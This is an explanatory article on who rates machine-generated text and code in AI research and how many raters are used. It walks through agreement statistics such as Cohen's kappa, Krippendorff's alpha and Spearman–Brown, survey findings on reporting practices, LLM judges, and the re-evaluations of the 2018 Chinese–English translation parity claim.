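# Who should judge machine-generated code and text, and how many judges are needed: experts, students and crowd workers as raters

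## What raters do and how their agreement is measured

In research on artificial intelligence, human evaluation means having people read and judge what a program has written. The program may be a chatbot, a translation engine or a tool that writes software, and the judgement may be a score, a ranking or a yes or no. Computers can do some of the scoring, for instance by counting the words a machine translation shares with a human one. But van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, point out that such scores are hard to interpret and have repeatedly failed to match what readers think. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, report that researchers still treat human judgement as the standard for long texts.

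A professional translator, a second-year student and a low-paid crowd worker may notice different faults in the same paragraph, and it isn't obvious how many raters of each kind a study needs. Researchers often defend their choice by reporting how well their raters agreed, so it helps to know how they calculate that figure and what it doesn't measure.

### A small study from start to finish

Suppose a software company wants to know which of two language models writes better summaries of bug reports, users' descriptions of problems with a program. The two models are the *systems*. Each system summarises the same 40 bug reports, which gives 80 summaries. Each summary is an *item*, one piece of output to judge.

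The company next chooses its criteria, accuracy and clarity, and scores them separately. Van der Lee and colleagues recommend using separate criteria rather than a single mark for quality, and defining each one explicitly, because research groups use words like "fluency", "naturalness" and "readability" in overlapping ways. The written instructions also need to cover awkward cases, such as whether a missing detail is as bad as an invented one, or whether a wrong version number is a small slip or a serious one. A practice round with one very good and one very bad summary lets the raters calibrate before their scores count.

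The raters could score each summary from 1 to 7, or they could see both systems' summaries of the same bug report side by side and pick the better one. Mei and colleagues reviewed 284 conference papers on long-form text generation by hand and found that 26% used yes-or-no judgements, 22% pairwise choices, 22% Likert scales (the familiar "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree") and 21% numeric scales. Some evidence suggests that people rank more consistently than they score. However, the number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems, from one per bug report for two systems to fifteen for six. Pairwise choices also don't show whether either summary is good.

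The company picks the seven-point scale and recruits twelve computer science students. Each student scores the accuracy of 20 summaries, and three students score each summary, for 240 scores in all. The students read the summaries in random order, because if everyone read one system's summaries first, fatigue would affect only the other system's scores.

Researchers then combine the three scores for each summary into one, the *pooled label*. If the students give a summary 6, 5 and 2, the mean is 4.3 and the median is 5. For yes-or-no judgements the usual method is a majority vote. Only around 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues examined describe a way of settling disagreements. Among these, majority voting was the most common method (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and discussion until the raters agreed (17%). The choice of method can matter because the student who gave the 2 may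 have been careless or may have been the only one to notice a mistake.

Finally, the company averages the pooled labels for each system and gets, say, 5.3 and 4.9. The gap of 0.4 is meaningful only if it is unlikely to have come from the chance selection of these reports and students. Using more reports or more students reduces the effect of chance, though at different rates.

### Kinds of rater, and two ways of counting them

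The twelve students are *student raters*, undergraduate or graduate students whom researchers recruit to rate output, usually from the relevant field. A *domain expert* has professional training or experience in the kind of work being judged. Here, that might be an engineer who sorts bug reports for a living. Papers often use "expert" more loosely. A *crowd worker* does short paid tasks through an online platform, and usually nobody has checked what the worker knows about the subject. Some studies mix the three.

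van der Lee and colleagues separate expert-focused designs, in which a handful of specialists look for problems, from reader-focused designs with a larger group of ordinary readers. They prefer the latter where possible. Their reason is that experts bring opinions of their own, and earlier work found that expert judgements predict the reactions of general readers only to a limited extent. This is a good argument for weather reports and news stories. It carries less weight for code, which hardly anyone but programmers reads.

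The company's study has a *panel size* of twelve but only three *raters per item*. These two numbers are easy to confuse, and a phrase like "twelve annotators" doesn't settle which one a paper means: twelve people may have read every item, or each may have read a separate twelfth of them. In the second case there is no overlap at all, and nobody can say whether the raters would have agreed. (Many published panels are small enough, at two or three people, that everyone reads everything.)

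### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

In a simpler example, two raters, A and B, each accept or reject the same 100 code changes, which are proposed edits to a program.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| A rejects | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 60 + 15 = 75 changes, so *percent agreement*, also called observed agreement, is 0.75. But two people who never read the code would also agree fairly often. Rater A accepts 75% of changes and rater B accepts 70%. If each assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both accept 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.525 of the changes and both reject 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.60.

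Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was available beyond chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

The two raters achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse.

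Correcting for chance also makes different kinds of question easier to compare. Artstein and Poesio (2008) explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two people choosing at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, while with three labels they agree a third of the time. When Mei and colleagues checked agreement in their own survey, raters reached 81% agreement on yes-or-no questions and 69% on multiple-choice questions, but the kappas were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. A model paragraph later in the same paper, offered as a template for reporting, gives different figures for the yes-or-no questions, 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54.

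McHugh (2012), writing about clinical data, argues that kappa's correction for chance assumes that raters guess on every item, independently of one another, which trained raters seldom do. Kappa may therefore underestimate agreement. McHugh advises calculating both kappa and percent agreement, and van der Lee and colleagues likewise recommend reporting both, with a confidence interval for kappa.

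An agreement coefficient cannot correct for raters having conferred. Artstein and Poesio report three requirements from Klaus Krippendorff, a leading authority on coding texts: raters must work independently, they must follow written instructions fixed in advance, and researchers must choose them by stated criteria that others could apply. Long-standing collaborators are a poor choice because they may agree only through knowing what the project is after, and strangers given the same instructions might not agree.

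### More raters and finer scales

Cohen's kappa works only for two raters. Fleiss' kappa handles more by counting the pairs of raters who agree on each item. If three people judge a code change and two accept it, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that change is 0.33. The chance term uses the overall share of each label, regardless of who gave it. Different people can therefore rate different items, which suits the company with its twelve students and three readers per summary.

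Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and the researcher can decide how much weight to give each kind of disagreement. If the weight is the squared distance on a seven-point scale, a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 2 against a 7 counts as 25. Fleiss' kappa treats both as equal disagreements. Artstein and Poesio note that different distances yield different alphas for the same data, which makes a given value hard to interpret. For simple labels, the choice of coefficient makes little difference. On the 100 code changes above, Fleiss' method gives 0.373 and alpha gives 0.376.

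For numerical scores, many researchers use the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. A value of 0.8 means that 80% of the variation reflects the items. A paper should name the version it used, because there are several. A rater who marks every item two points below the others lowers the figure under "absolute agreement" but not under "consistency", because the ranking of the items is unchanged. There are also separate versions for the score of one rater and for the mean of several, and the second is normally higher.

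### Where "fair" and "substantial" come from

Papers often describe kappa values using terms that usually come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Their scale runs from "slight" (0.00–0.20) through "fair" (0.21–0.40), "moderate" (0.41–0.60) and "substantial" (0.61–0.80) to "almost perfect". They devised it to discuss one example, in which two neurologists sorted the same patient records into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 64 of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 33 of 69 from New Orleans, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and did not derive them from the harm that a given amount of disagreement does.

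Other writers use different thresholds. Computational linguists borrowed a convention from Krippendorff in which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions, though Krippendorff later treated 0.8 as the bare minimum for serious purposes. McHugh would place little confidence in any study with a kappa below 0.60. The statistics text *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* reproduces a version of the scale by Douglas Altman that replaces "substantial" with "good". A kappa of 0.65 is substantial, good, just about adequate or too low for even a tentative conclusion, depending on whom the researcher cites. Reporting the number and the consequences of being wrong is more useful than reporting the adjective.

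### High agreement, low kappa

Now suppose the code changes come from a much better system, and nearly all of them deserve acceptance. Raters A and B both accept 92, both reject 2, and disagree on the remaining 6, of which each rater accepts three. Percent agreement rises to 0.94. But each rater accepts 95% of the changes, so chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37. This is almost the same kappa as before, when the raters disagreed on a quarter of the changes.

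Raters can agree often and still have a low kappa. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it turns up regularly. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* (2026), eight raters applied a clinical checklist to 20 extracts from medical records. On one item they reached 97% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.027. On five others, everyone gave the same answer every time, so the researchers could not compute kappa because the scores didn't vary. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting the reasoning from court decisions, the scores for summary form matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Another measure in the same study, whose counts spread widely over the scale, had a weighted kappa of 0.91.

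Artstein and Poesio argue that kappa's low value on lopsided data is justified. When one label is very common, raters can agree almost all the time without telling good from bad, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare label. Artstein and Poesio show that kappa in this situation is close to the fraction of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also assigned. In the example, A rejected five changes and B rejected only two of those five, so the fraction is 0.40. Anyone who wants the panel to catch bad code should worry about that, even though the raters agreed on 94% of the changes.

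Some researchers use a different coefficient. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), whose validation labels are lopsided by design, omits kappa and reports raw agreement alongside Gwet's AC1 and PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). For two labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, so the 94% becomes 0.88. PABAK avoids kappa's collapse, but two raters who accepted every change without reading it would score a perfect 1. The safest course is to print the whole table of counts, from which readers can calculate any coefficient they like. The table would also show how little evidence there is about the rare label, with only five rejections per rater.

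### What averaging several raters buys

Agreement between individual raters is not the end of the matter, because most studies use the pooled label. *Reliability* is how consistent a score would be if another set of similar raters did the job again, and a mean of several scores is more reliable than one score. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain:

R_k = kR_1 / (1 + (k − 1)R_1)

Here R_1 is the reliability of a single rater's score, for example a single-rater intraclass correlation, and R_k is the reliability of the mean of k raters. If the total variance of a single rater's scores is scaled to one, real differences between items contribute R_1 and rater error contributes 1 − R_1. Averaging the scores of k independent raters leaves the first part unchanged and divides the second by k. The share of real variance is then R_1 / (R_1 + (1 − R_1)/k), and multiplying top and bottom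 by k gives the formula.

| Reliability of one rater | Mean of 3 | Mean of 5 | Mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.5, going from one rater to three adds 0.25, while going from five to ten adds only 0.08. Ten noisy raters with a reliability of 0.2 each are together still less reliable than one good rater at 0.8. The k in the formula is the number of raters per item, so when the company's twelve students read in groups of three, each item's combined rating has the reliability of three raters.

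The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent, so that one person's harshness offsets another's leniency. Hiring more raters doesn't cancel errors that all of them share.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

If the three students rating the bug report summaries are in a hurry, they may score accuracy without opening the original reports. One summary might say that the program crashes when the user saves a file, when the report says it crashed when the user opened one. The summary is smooth and specific, so all three students give it a 6 for accuracy. If they treat the other 79 summaries the same way, percent agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation will all be high, but the scores will measure how plausible a summary sounds rather than how accurate it is.

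These scores lack *validity* because they don't measure the quality the study claims to measure. Ten more students with the same habit would add ten more sixes. Reliability still matters, since scores that change with every new set of raters can't measure much. Artstein and Poesio treat it as a precondition for validity but warn that it doesn't guarantee it, because two observers can share a prejudice. The two are easy to confuse. McHugh, for example, interprets percent agreement as the percentage of the data that are correct, which would be true only if raters never made the same mistake on the same item.

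Low agreement is also ambiguous. The instructions may be vague or the raters careless, but competent readers may also differ about what makes a summary clear, in which case forcing them to agree would discard information. An agreement coefficient can't distinguish between these explanations. To check validity, a study needs to compare the ratings with something from outside the panel, such as errors whose location the researchers already know or ratings from a second panel with different knowledge.

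### The panel as a yardstick for machines

Researchers have recently begun to use human ratings to check LLM judges as well. An *LLM judge* is a large language model that receives an item and instructions, much as a rater would, and returns a score or a preference. It is far cheaper than a panel of human raters, and half of the papers that Mei and colleagues checked by hand used one. To show that the judge can be trusted, researchers usually compare its scores with human scores on a sample of items. At EMNLP, a large conference on language technology, the share of papers using people and LLM judges on the same criteria rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025. Mei and colleagues found no obvious improvement in how such studies report their human ratings.

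The arithmetic above also applies to these comparisons. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers. The best judge matched the reference labels 84.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.511, and every judge's raw agreement was at least 33 points higher than its kappa. The paper attributes the gap to evenly balanced labels, which seems backwards, since balanced labels keep chance agreement low. Whatever its cause, the gap is a good reason not to take "85% agreement with humans" at face value.

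Noise in the human labels also limits how closely a judge can match them. If the pooled label has a reliability of 0.75, a judge that tracked true quality perfectly would correlate with the label at only about 0.87, the square root of 0.75. Errors that the judge shares with the raters raise its measured agreement. If the students rated the summaries without opening the bug reports, an LLM judge that rewards smooth, specific prose will match them closely, and a judge that checks each summary against its report will look worse.

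## Who rates and how many: what published studies report

Mei and colleagues read 284 conference papers by hand and found that human evaluations of long machine-generated text used a median of three raters and 170 items, among the papers that reported each number. Almost a quarter of the papers don't give the number of raters.

Mei and colleagues started with 9,172 papers from the main language-technology conferences of 2023 to 2025. A keyword search and a majority vote of three language models narrowed these to 1,891 that seemed to study long-form generation and use human evaluation. They then sampled 356 papers from 2024 and 2025, of which 72 did not qualify. The survey leaves out machine translation and code generation, so its figures mostly describe work on chatbots, summaries, question answering, stories and safety.

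The survey is itself a rating study. Five raters trained for three weeks and then read separate batches, so most papers had only one rater. One of the lead authors re-checked 105 papers that others had read. The raters gave a paper credit for any information at all on a point, so the table below reflects a lenient standard.

| Detail of the human evaluation | Share of papers that report it |
|---|---|
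| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Anything about who the raters were | 71% |
| An agreement figure | 46% |
| Where the raters came from | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| A standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| A power analysis | 0% |

Among papers that give the number of raters, 32% had three and 20% had two. The number of items ranged from 10 to 23,040. Mei and colleagues report raters per study but not raters per item, so a study with three raters and 170 texts could rest on 510 judgements if every rater judged every text, or on 170 if the raters divided the texts among themselves.

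None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates before a study begins how many items and raters it needs for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The many researchers who chose three raters therefore didn't base that number on an estimate of what three raters could detect.

Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% report how well the raters agreed. A paper can legitimately omit this figure, for example when raters discuss each item until they reach a common answer. But only 14 of the 284 papers describe such a process, so it explains few of the omissions.

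Among papers that say something about their raters, 31% used students, 50% used people whom the authors describe as domain experts, and 13% used the authors themselves. The survey asked about each group separately, so a doctoral student whom a paper calls an expert could count twice. Authors are the most worrying choice. They may recognise their own system's output even without labels, and they share the project's idea of what good output looks like. (All five raters in the survey were also its authors, though looking up whether a paper mentions payment leaves less room for wishful thinking than scoring one's own chatbot.)

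### Examples from code research

The counts for code are older and less detailed. *Automatic Code Summarization* (2019) reviews 41 papers on programs that write short English descriptions of source code. People scored the descriptions in 23 of those papers. The review identifies these raters only as software practitioners or students and doesn't give the number of each. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that few studies of code written by language models involve human reviewers. It cites one in which a single master's student in data analytics scored every solution from 1 to 5 for qualities such as readability and clear logic.

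Individual studies show how researchers set up rating panels, but not how common each setup is. On some panels, two people read everything. In *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* (2025), two annotators rated descriptions of 100 Java snippets. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), two people with expertise in the relevant programming languages scored 450 model responses. The workload can be heavy. In *LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* (2026), an "expert" and a graduate student each read 17 candidate commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, for each of 50 changes. They scored every message for clarity, completeness and correctness, which comes to 2,550 scores per person.

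Other panels consist of students. For *ATOM* (2019), four doctoral and two master's students scored commit messages from 0 to 4 on how similar in meaning they were to a reference message. *Brevity is the Soul of Wit* (2025) also used six raters, with the same scale and question, to test a newer system. In *AutoReproduce* (2025), three doctoral students, a master's student and an undergraduate scored programs meant to reproduce the experiments in research papers. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) had 21 graduate students judge the reasoning that language models write out before producing code, with three students assigned to each task.

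The 18 raters in *A Sketch-Based Neural Model for Generating Commit Messages from Diffs* (2021) were professionals who had majored in computer science, and each scored between 36 and 50 messages from a test set of 436 examples. Each example was therefore read 1.5 to 2.1 times on average, which is less than in the study with 21 students and about the same as in a study where two raters read everything. *ATOM* reports 100 randomly selected commits "for each participant", so it is unclear how many commits its six raters had in common.

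*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), which studied the raters themselves, had the largest panel among these examples. Its 86 raters, about two-thirds of them professional developers, judged machine-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true at some point in a program.

The small size of a panel matters more when its scores become the standard for LLM judges. He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, reviewed 42 studies of LLM judges in software engineering and criticised the field's reliance on small human-rated datasets, citing examples with 450, 420 and 363 items. Two people scored the 450-item dataset. In the study that used the 450 items, older measures based on overlapping text matched the human scores for code summaries better than LLM judges did. Another study found the reverse. He, Shi and colleagues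 attribute such contradictions to differences in data, prompts and model settings. The number of raters per item also varies. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examines existing benchmarks with three raters per item for code summaries and nine for code readability.

### Who counts as an expert

The 50% of papers with "expert" raters are those whose authors describe their raters that way, and authors use the word loosely. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models plan, draft and revise long texts. To check their LLM judge, they hired 36 "expert annotators" with backgrounds in writing. According to an appendix, all 36 had at least a bachelor's degree, and 23 were still working towards a master's or doctorate. Most had studied subjects such as literature, history or journalism, and seven came from fields such as environmental engineering and computer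 science. The appendix doesn't mention any professional writing or editing. Two of the annotators scored each text, with a kappa of 0.71.

An earlier survey found the same habit. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LONGEVAL*, collected 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more, published between 2018 and 2022. Only 44 of the papers had people evaluate the long summaries, usually fewer than 50 of them. In 33 papers several people rated each summary, but only 12 reported agreement. The raters were as follows:

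| Raters, as the papers describe them | Papers |
|---|---|
| Graduate students or researchers | 13 |
| No details | 11 |
| Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk | 9 |
| Native English speakers, no further details | 5 |
| People with extensive prior experience, no further details | 3 |
| Freelancers hired through Upwork | 2 |
| Non-expert volunteers | 1 |

Krishna and colleagues classify 17 papers as using experts and note that these experts were often graduate students. The groups in the table that could count as experts total 18, because the table covers 44 papers and the text covers 43. Being a "native English speaker" hardly qualifies someone to check a summary of a biomedical paper, and "extensive prior experience" is very vague.

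*LLM-Enhanced Commit Message Generation via Issue Information* says that the expert and the graduate student who rated the 850 commit messages both had "substantial software development experience", so it is hard to tell what set the expert apart.

Graduate students can be domain experts for some tasks. In *DeepSurvey-Bench* (2026), two doctoral students and an experienced researcher rated 40 machine-written surveys of scientific literature. All three had relevant experience, having written such surveys themselves. The texts used in *RAVEL* include fiction, essays, reports and contracts, and a literature student who judges short stories well may judge contracts poorly. It would help if papers reported each rater's job, years of experience and any screening test score instead of using the word "expert". *ATOM* reports some of this, stating that its students had one to five years of experience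 with Java and that none was a co-author.

### Reasons for the choice

The best-documented obstacle to human rating is the time and money it takes. Twenty of the papers in the *LONGEVAL* survey report that rating long summaries is slow, difficult and expensive. Buse, Sadowski and Weimer (2011), in *Benefits and Barriers of User Evaluation in Software Engineering Research*, surveyed more than 100 researchers about barriers to user studies. According to He and colleagues, 84% agreed that human evaluation is problematic, mainly because of the time, money and specialised knowledge it takes. The survey covered user studies in general, including coding tasks and questionnaires, so the figure isn't specific to rating output. *AutoReproduce* gives a more direct measure, reporting that raters needed 15 to 25 minutes per program. At that rate, three people rating 100 programs each would need 75 to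 125 hours in total.

These figures explain why panels are small, but they don't show that a small panel is enough. Qualified raters are also sometimes affordable. For one of their own experiments, Krishna and colleagues paid three freelancers $20 an hour. All three had extensive professional experience of reading research papers, and two had doctorates in biomedical fields. The researchers expected each freelancer to take six hours to rate 30 summaries, which comes to about $120 per rater.

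Many panels probably consist of students because they are easier to recruit, but readers usually have to infer this, since most papers don't say where their raters came from. *What's (Not) Working in Programmer User Studies?*, which draws on interviews with 26 researchers, starts from the observation that studies with programmers can be hard to run and that researchers may avoid them for that reason. Recruiting outside one's own department takes effort. For the study of assertions, the researchers used mailing lists and Slack channels at three universities, asked contacts at software companies to spread the word, and offered a $12 gift card. They kept 86 of the 106 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks. The participants were mostly professionals but still young, with a mean age of 27.

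Researchers often justify the numbers they use by citing earlier studies. *Enhancing Neural Code Representation with Additional Context* justifies its 100 snippets as consistent with earlier work. *RACE* (2022), in which four volunteers rated commit messages for 50 code changes, also follows previous studies in its human evaluation, and the study with 18 professionals took its survey design from an earlier one. Copying a design is reasonable because it makes results easier to compare. The 2019 review of code summarisation describes one study that reused an earlier design for this reason, with four computer science students as raters. But comparability doesn't show that the original number was large enough. If none of the earlier studies calculated how many snippets it needed, using the same number again doesn't make it better justified.

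Studies often assume that raters should be skilled, with little argument for it. He and colleagues assume that experienced developers are the ideal judges of machine-generated software. Thirteen papers in the *LONGEVAL* survey say that long summaries need expert raters, especially in technical fields such as biomedicine. That is plausible, because a lay reader may not recognise a wrong claim about a drug trial even with the source at hand. Krishna and colleagues give more evidence than most, citing earlier findings against non-expert raters and running a small test of their own with planted errors.

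The skill a rater needs also depends on the question. *ATOM* asked students whether two short messages meant roughly the same thing, which probably requires little professional experience. Deciding whether a message describes a code change correctly requires understanding the code. For *AutoReproduce*, raters also had to understand a research paper, and the researchers gave them summaries written by language models to speed this up. If a summary misdescribed the method, every rater who relied on it could make the same mistake.

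Some papers defend their choice of raters afterwards by citing agreement among them. *RACE* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 among its four volunteers and concludes that the scores are reliable. The 21 graduate students in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* reached intraclass correlations between 0.86 and 0.93, and *DeepSurvey-Bench* reports average agreement above 0.80 among its three human raters. These values are high, but they don't measure whether students were suitable raters.

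## Machine translation: crowd workers and professional translators

Having people with different backgrounds rate the same output is one way to test whether a group of raters suits a task. Translation researchers have done this repeatedly since 2018, when Microsoft announced that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals do.

### The 2018 parity claim

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) used texts from the 2017 translation system competition run by WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. It defined a system as having reached human parity if there was no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for its translations and their scores for human translations of the same text.

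Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The sentences came in random order, without the rest of the article. Each of the six rating campaigns used 15 workers, and each task was given to three of them. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers, and they rescaled each worker's scores to correct for differences in how harshly workers rated.

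On the set of sentences tested three times, Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5. The difference wasn't significant, so the system met the definition. Google Translate averaged 54.1.

However, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. In five of the six campaigns, the professional translation had a higher rescaled score than any version of Microsoft's system. The campaigns weren't independent, since three used the same sentences and almost the same workers, but the pattern still suggests a small difference that a single campaign, with a little over 600 scores per system, could easily miss.

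### Two re-evaluations

Microsoft released its data, and two groups put the same translations in front of new raters within months.

Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, recruited two professional translators and three researchers in language technology who spoke Chinese and English but had no translation qualifications. The raters worked through 49 news articles in order. For each sentence they ranked three English versions (the professional's, Microsoft's and Google's) and could see the sentences before and after it. The researchers then converted the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method that estimates strength from wins and losses. These are the results for the 41 articles that Chinese journalists had written in Chinese:

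| Raters | Human translation | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | −3.46 |
| Three researchers | 1.32 | 0.94 | −2.27 |

The professionals put the human translation clearly ahead of Microsoft's. The researchers put it ahead by about a third as much, and their difference wasn't significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more. On the 18 articles that everyone finished, their kappa was 0.254, against 0.130 among the researchers. Over all 49 articles, excluding the researcher who stopped early, the kappas were closer, at 0.265 for the professionals and 0.196 for the researchers.

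Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, used only professional translators as judges, with an average of 13.7 years of experience. Four translators compared the human and machine versions with the Chinese text and chose the more accurate one. Another four saw only the English versions and chose the one in better English. All eight judged both isolated sentences and whole articles. The percentages below are rounded.

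| Question and unit | Prefer machine | Tie | Prefer human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The preference for human translation was significant in every row except the first. When judging the accuracy of single sentences, experienced professionals did no better than Microsoft's crowd workers at telling human from machine translation.

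### Expertise, context and the original language

The two studies changed several things at once compared with Microsoft's, and the choice of raters was only one of them.

The results depended heavily on the language in which the texts were first written. WMT had built its 2017 test set by translating in both directions, so about half of the "Chinese" sentences were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler and therefore easier for a machine to translate. For these sentences, Toral and colleagues' raters put Microsoft's system slightly ahead of the human translator, though not significantly. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed the scores from Microsoft's own crowd workers using only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored significantly higher. The crowd workers had therefore detected a difference even though they judged isolated sentences,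 but the sentences translated from English had hidden it in the overall scores.

Context explains another part. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk describe an article about an app. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car". A rater who sees only one of those sentences cannot notice the inconsistency, whatever their training.

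Toral and colleagues' comparison best isolates the remaining factor, expertise, because both groups saw the same articles with the same context. But it had only five raters, and none of the non-experts was a crowd worker. All three non-experts were native Chinese speakers, while one of the two professionals was a native English speaker, so language background could account for some of the difference. Finding a significant result in one group but not the other also doesn't establish that the groups differ.

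Toral and colleagues suggest that non-experts are more lenient towards machine errors, but two of their examples fit a simpler reading, that untrained raters see smaller differences in general, whether those favour the human or the machine. In one example the human translator left out the word "loft", and in the other the human version contained a misspelling and several omissions. Both professionals ranked the human version below Microsoft's each time, while some of the researchers who served as non-expert raters called the two equal, overlooking the human's mistakes.

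The agreement figures are also weak evidence for using professionals. In Läubli and colleagues' experiment, the professionals' kappas for accuracy were 0.13 for whole articles and 0.14 for single sentences, about the same as among Toral's researchers, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Carelessness doesn't explain the low values, since the translators almost always spotted the nonsense items included as a check. They handled ties very differently, with one translator calling 15 of 50 articles a tie and another none.

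The two groups later combined their data in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020). They added a second professional translation, which an editor had heavily polished to sound natural in English. The polishing removed content, and raters no longer significantly preferred this version to the machine's for accuracy. A finding of "human parity" therefore also depends on which human translation is used for comparison. The groups recommend using professional raters, whole documents and texts originally written in the source language, but acknowledge that their own experiments used very few raters.

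WMT had already adopted the changes to texts and context in 2019. That year, human translations into Czech scored significantly higher than a system that had beaten them under the old rules.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

A score of 69 doesn't show what the rater objected to. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), raters mark individual errors, and a formula calculates the score from them. European research projects developed the framework between 2012 and 2018, and a team at Google adapted it for comparing translation systems.

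One sentence in Microsoft's 2018 test comes from an article about Hong Kong's Yulan festival, also known as the Hungry Ghost Festival. The machine's version ends with "'2016 Python Cultural Festival' is held at Victoria Park from 12 to 14 July." The Chinese sentence gives the days but no month, and the festival had not yet taken place.

The rater reads the sentence in its article, next to the Chinese, and highlights each stretch of text that contains an error. For each one, the rater picks a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style, and a more specific type within it. The rater then decides how serious the error is. A *major* error could mislead or confuse a reader, while a *minor* one is noticeable but doesn't change the meaning. In Google's version, a major error normally costs 5 points and a minor one 1 point. One rater might mark the sentence like this:

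| Marked words | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| July | Accuracy: addition | Major | 5 |
| is held | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |

The total is 11, and a perfect translation scores 0. A second rater might accept "is held" and give 10. A third might accept it too, treat the invented month as minor, and give 6. The sentence's score is the mean of the three, 9.

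Minor punctuation errors carry a penalty of only 0.1, and raters can record personal preferences with no penalty. They mark at most five errors per segment (usually a sentence), and a hopelessly garbled segment gets a penalty of 25, the same as five major errors.

Raters still have to use judgement, especially about severity. The weights are also a choice: the Google team tried values from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and the ability to tell systems apart. They didn't measure how much more harm a major error does to readers than a minor one.

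### One set of translations, several kinds of rater

The same team compared raters on a much larger scale in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021). They chose ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs from the 2020 WMT competition, covering 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. People wrote three of the German sets and two of the English sets, and machines produced the rest.

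They already had WMT's own ratings and collected three more sets:

| Ratings | Raters | Ratings per segment | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, English–German | 100 researchers and translators | 0.47 | 0–100 score |
| WMT, Chinese–English | 115 crowd workers | 0.86 | 0–100 score |
| Crowd scores | 276 for German, 70 for English | 1 | 0–6 score |
| Professional scores | 6 translators per language pair | 3 | 0–6 score |
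| Professional error marking | 6 other translators per language pair | 3 | MQM |

WMT's averages fall below one because WMT discarded ratings that failed its quality checks. Each professional who marked errors covered about 7,000 segments for German or 10,000 for English. For each article, the same three translators judged all ten versions without knowing where each came from.

When raters marked errors, every human translation received fewer error points than every machine translation. In German, the three human versions averaged between 0.75 and 1.41 error points per segment, and the best machine averaged 2.02. In English, the two human versions averaged 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine averaged 5.03. These results are for systems from 2020, not current ones.

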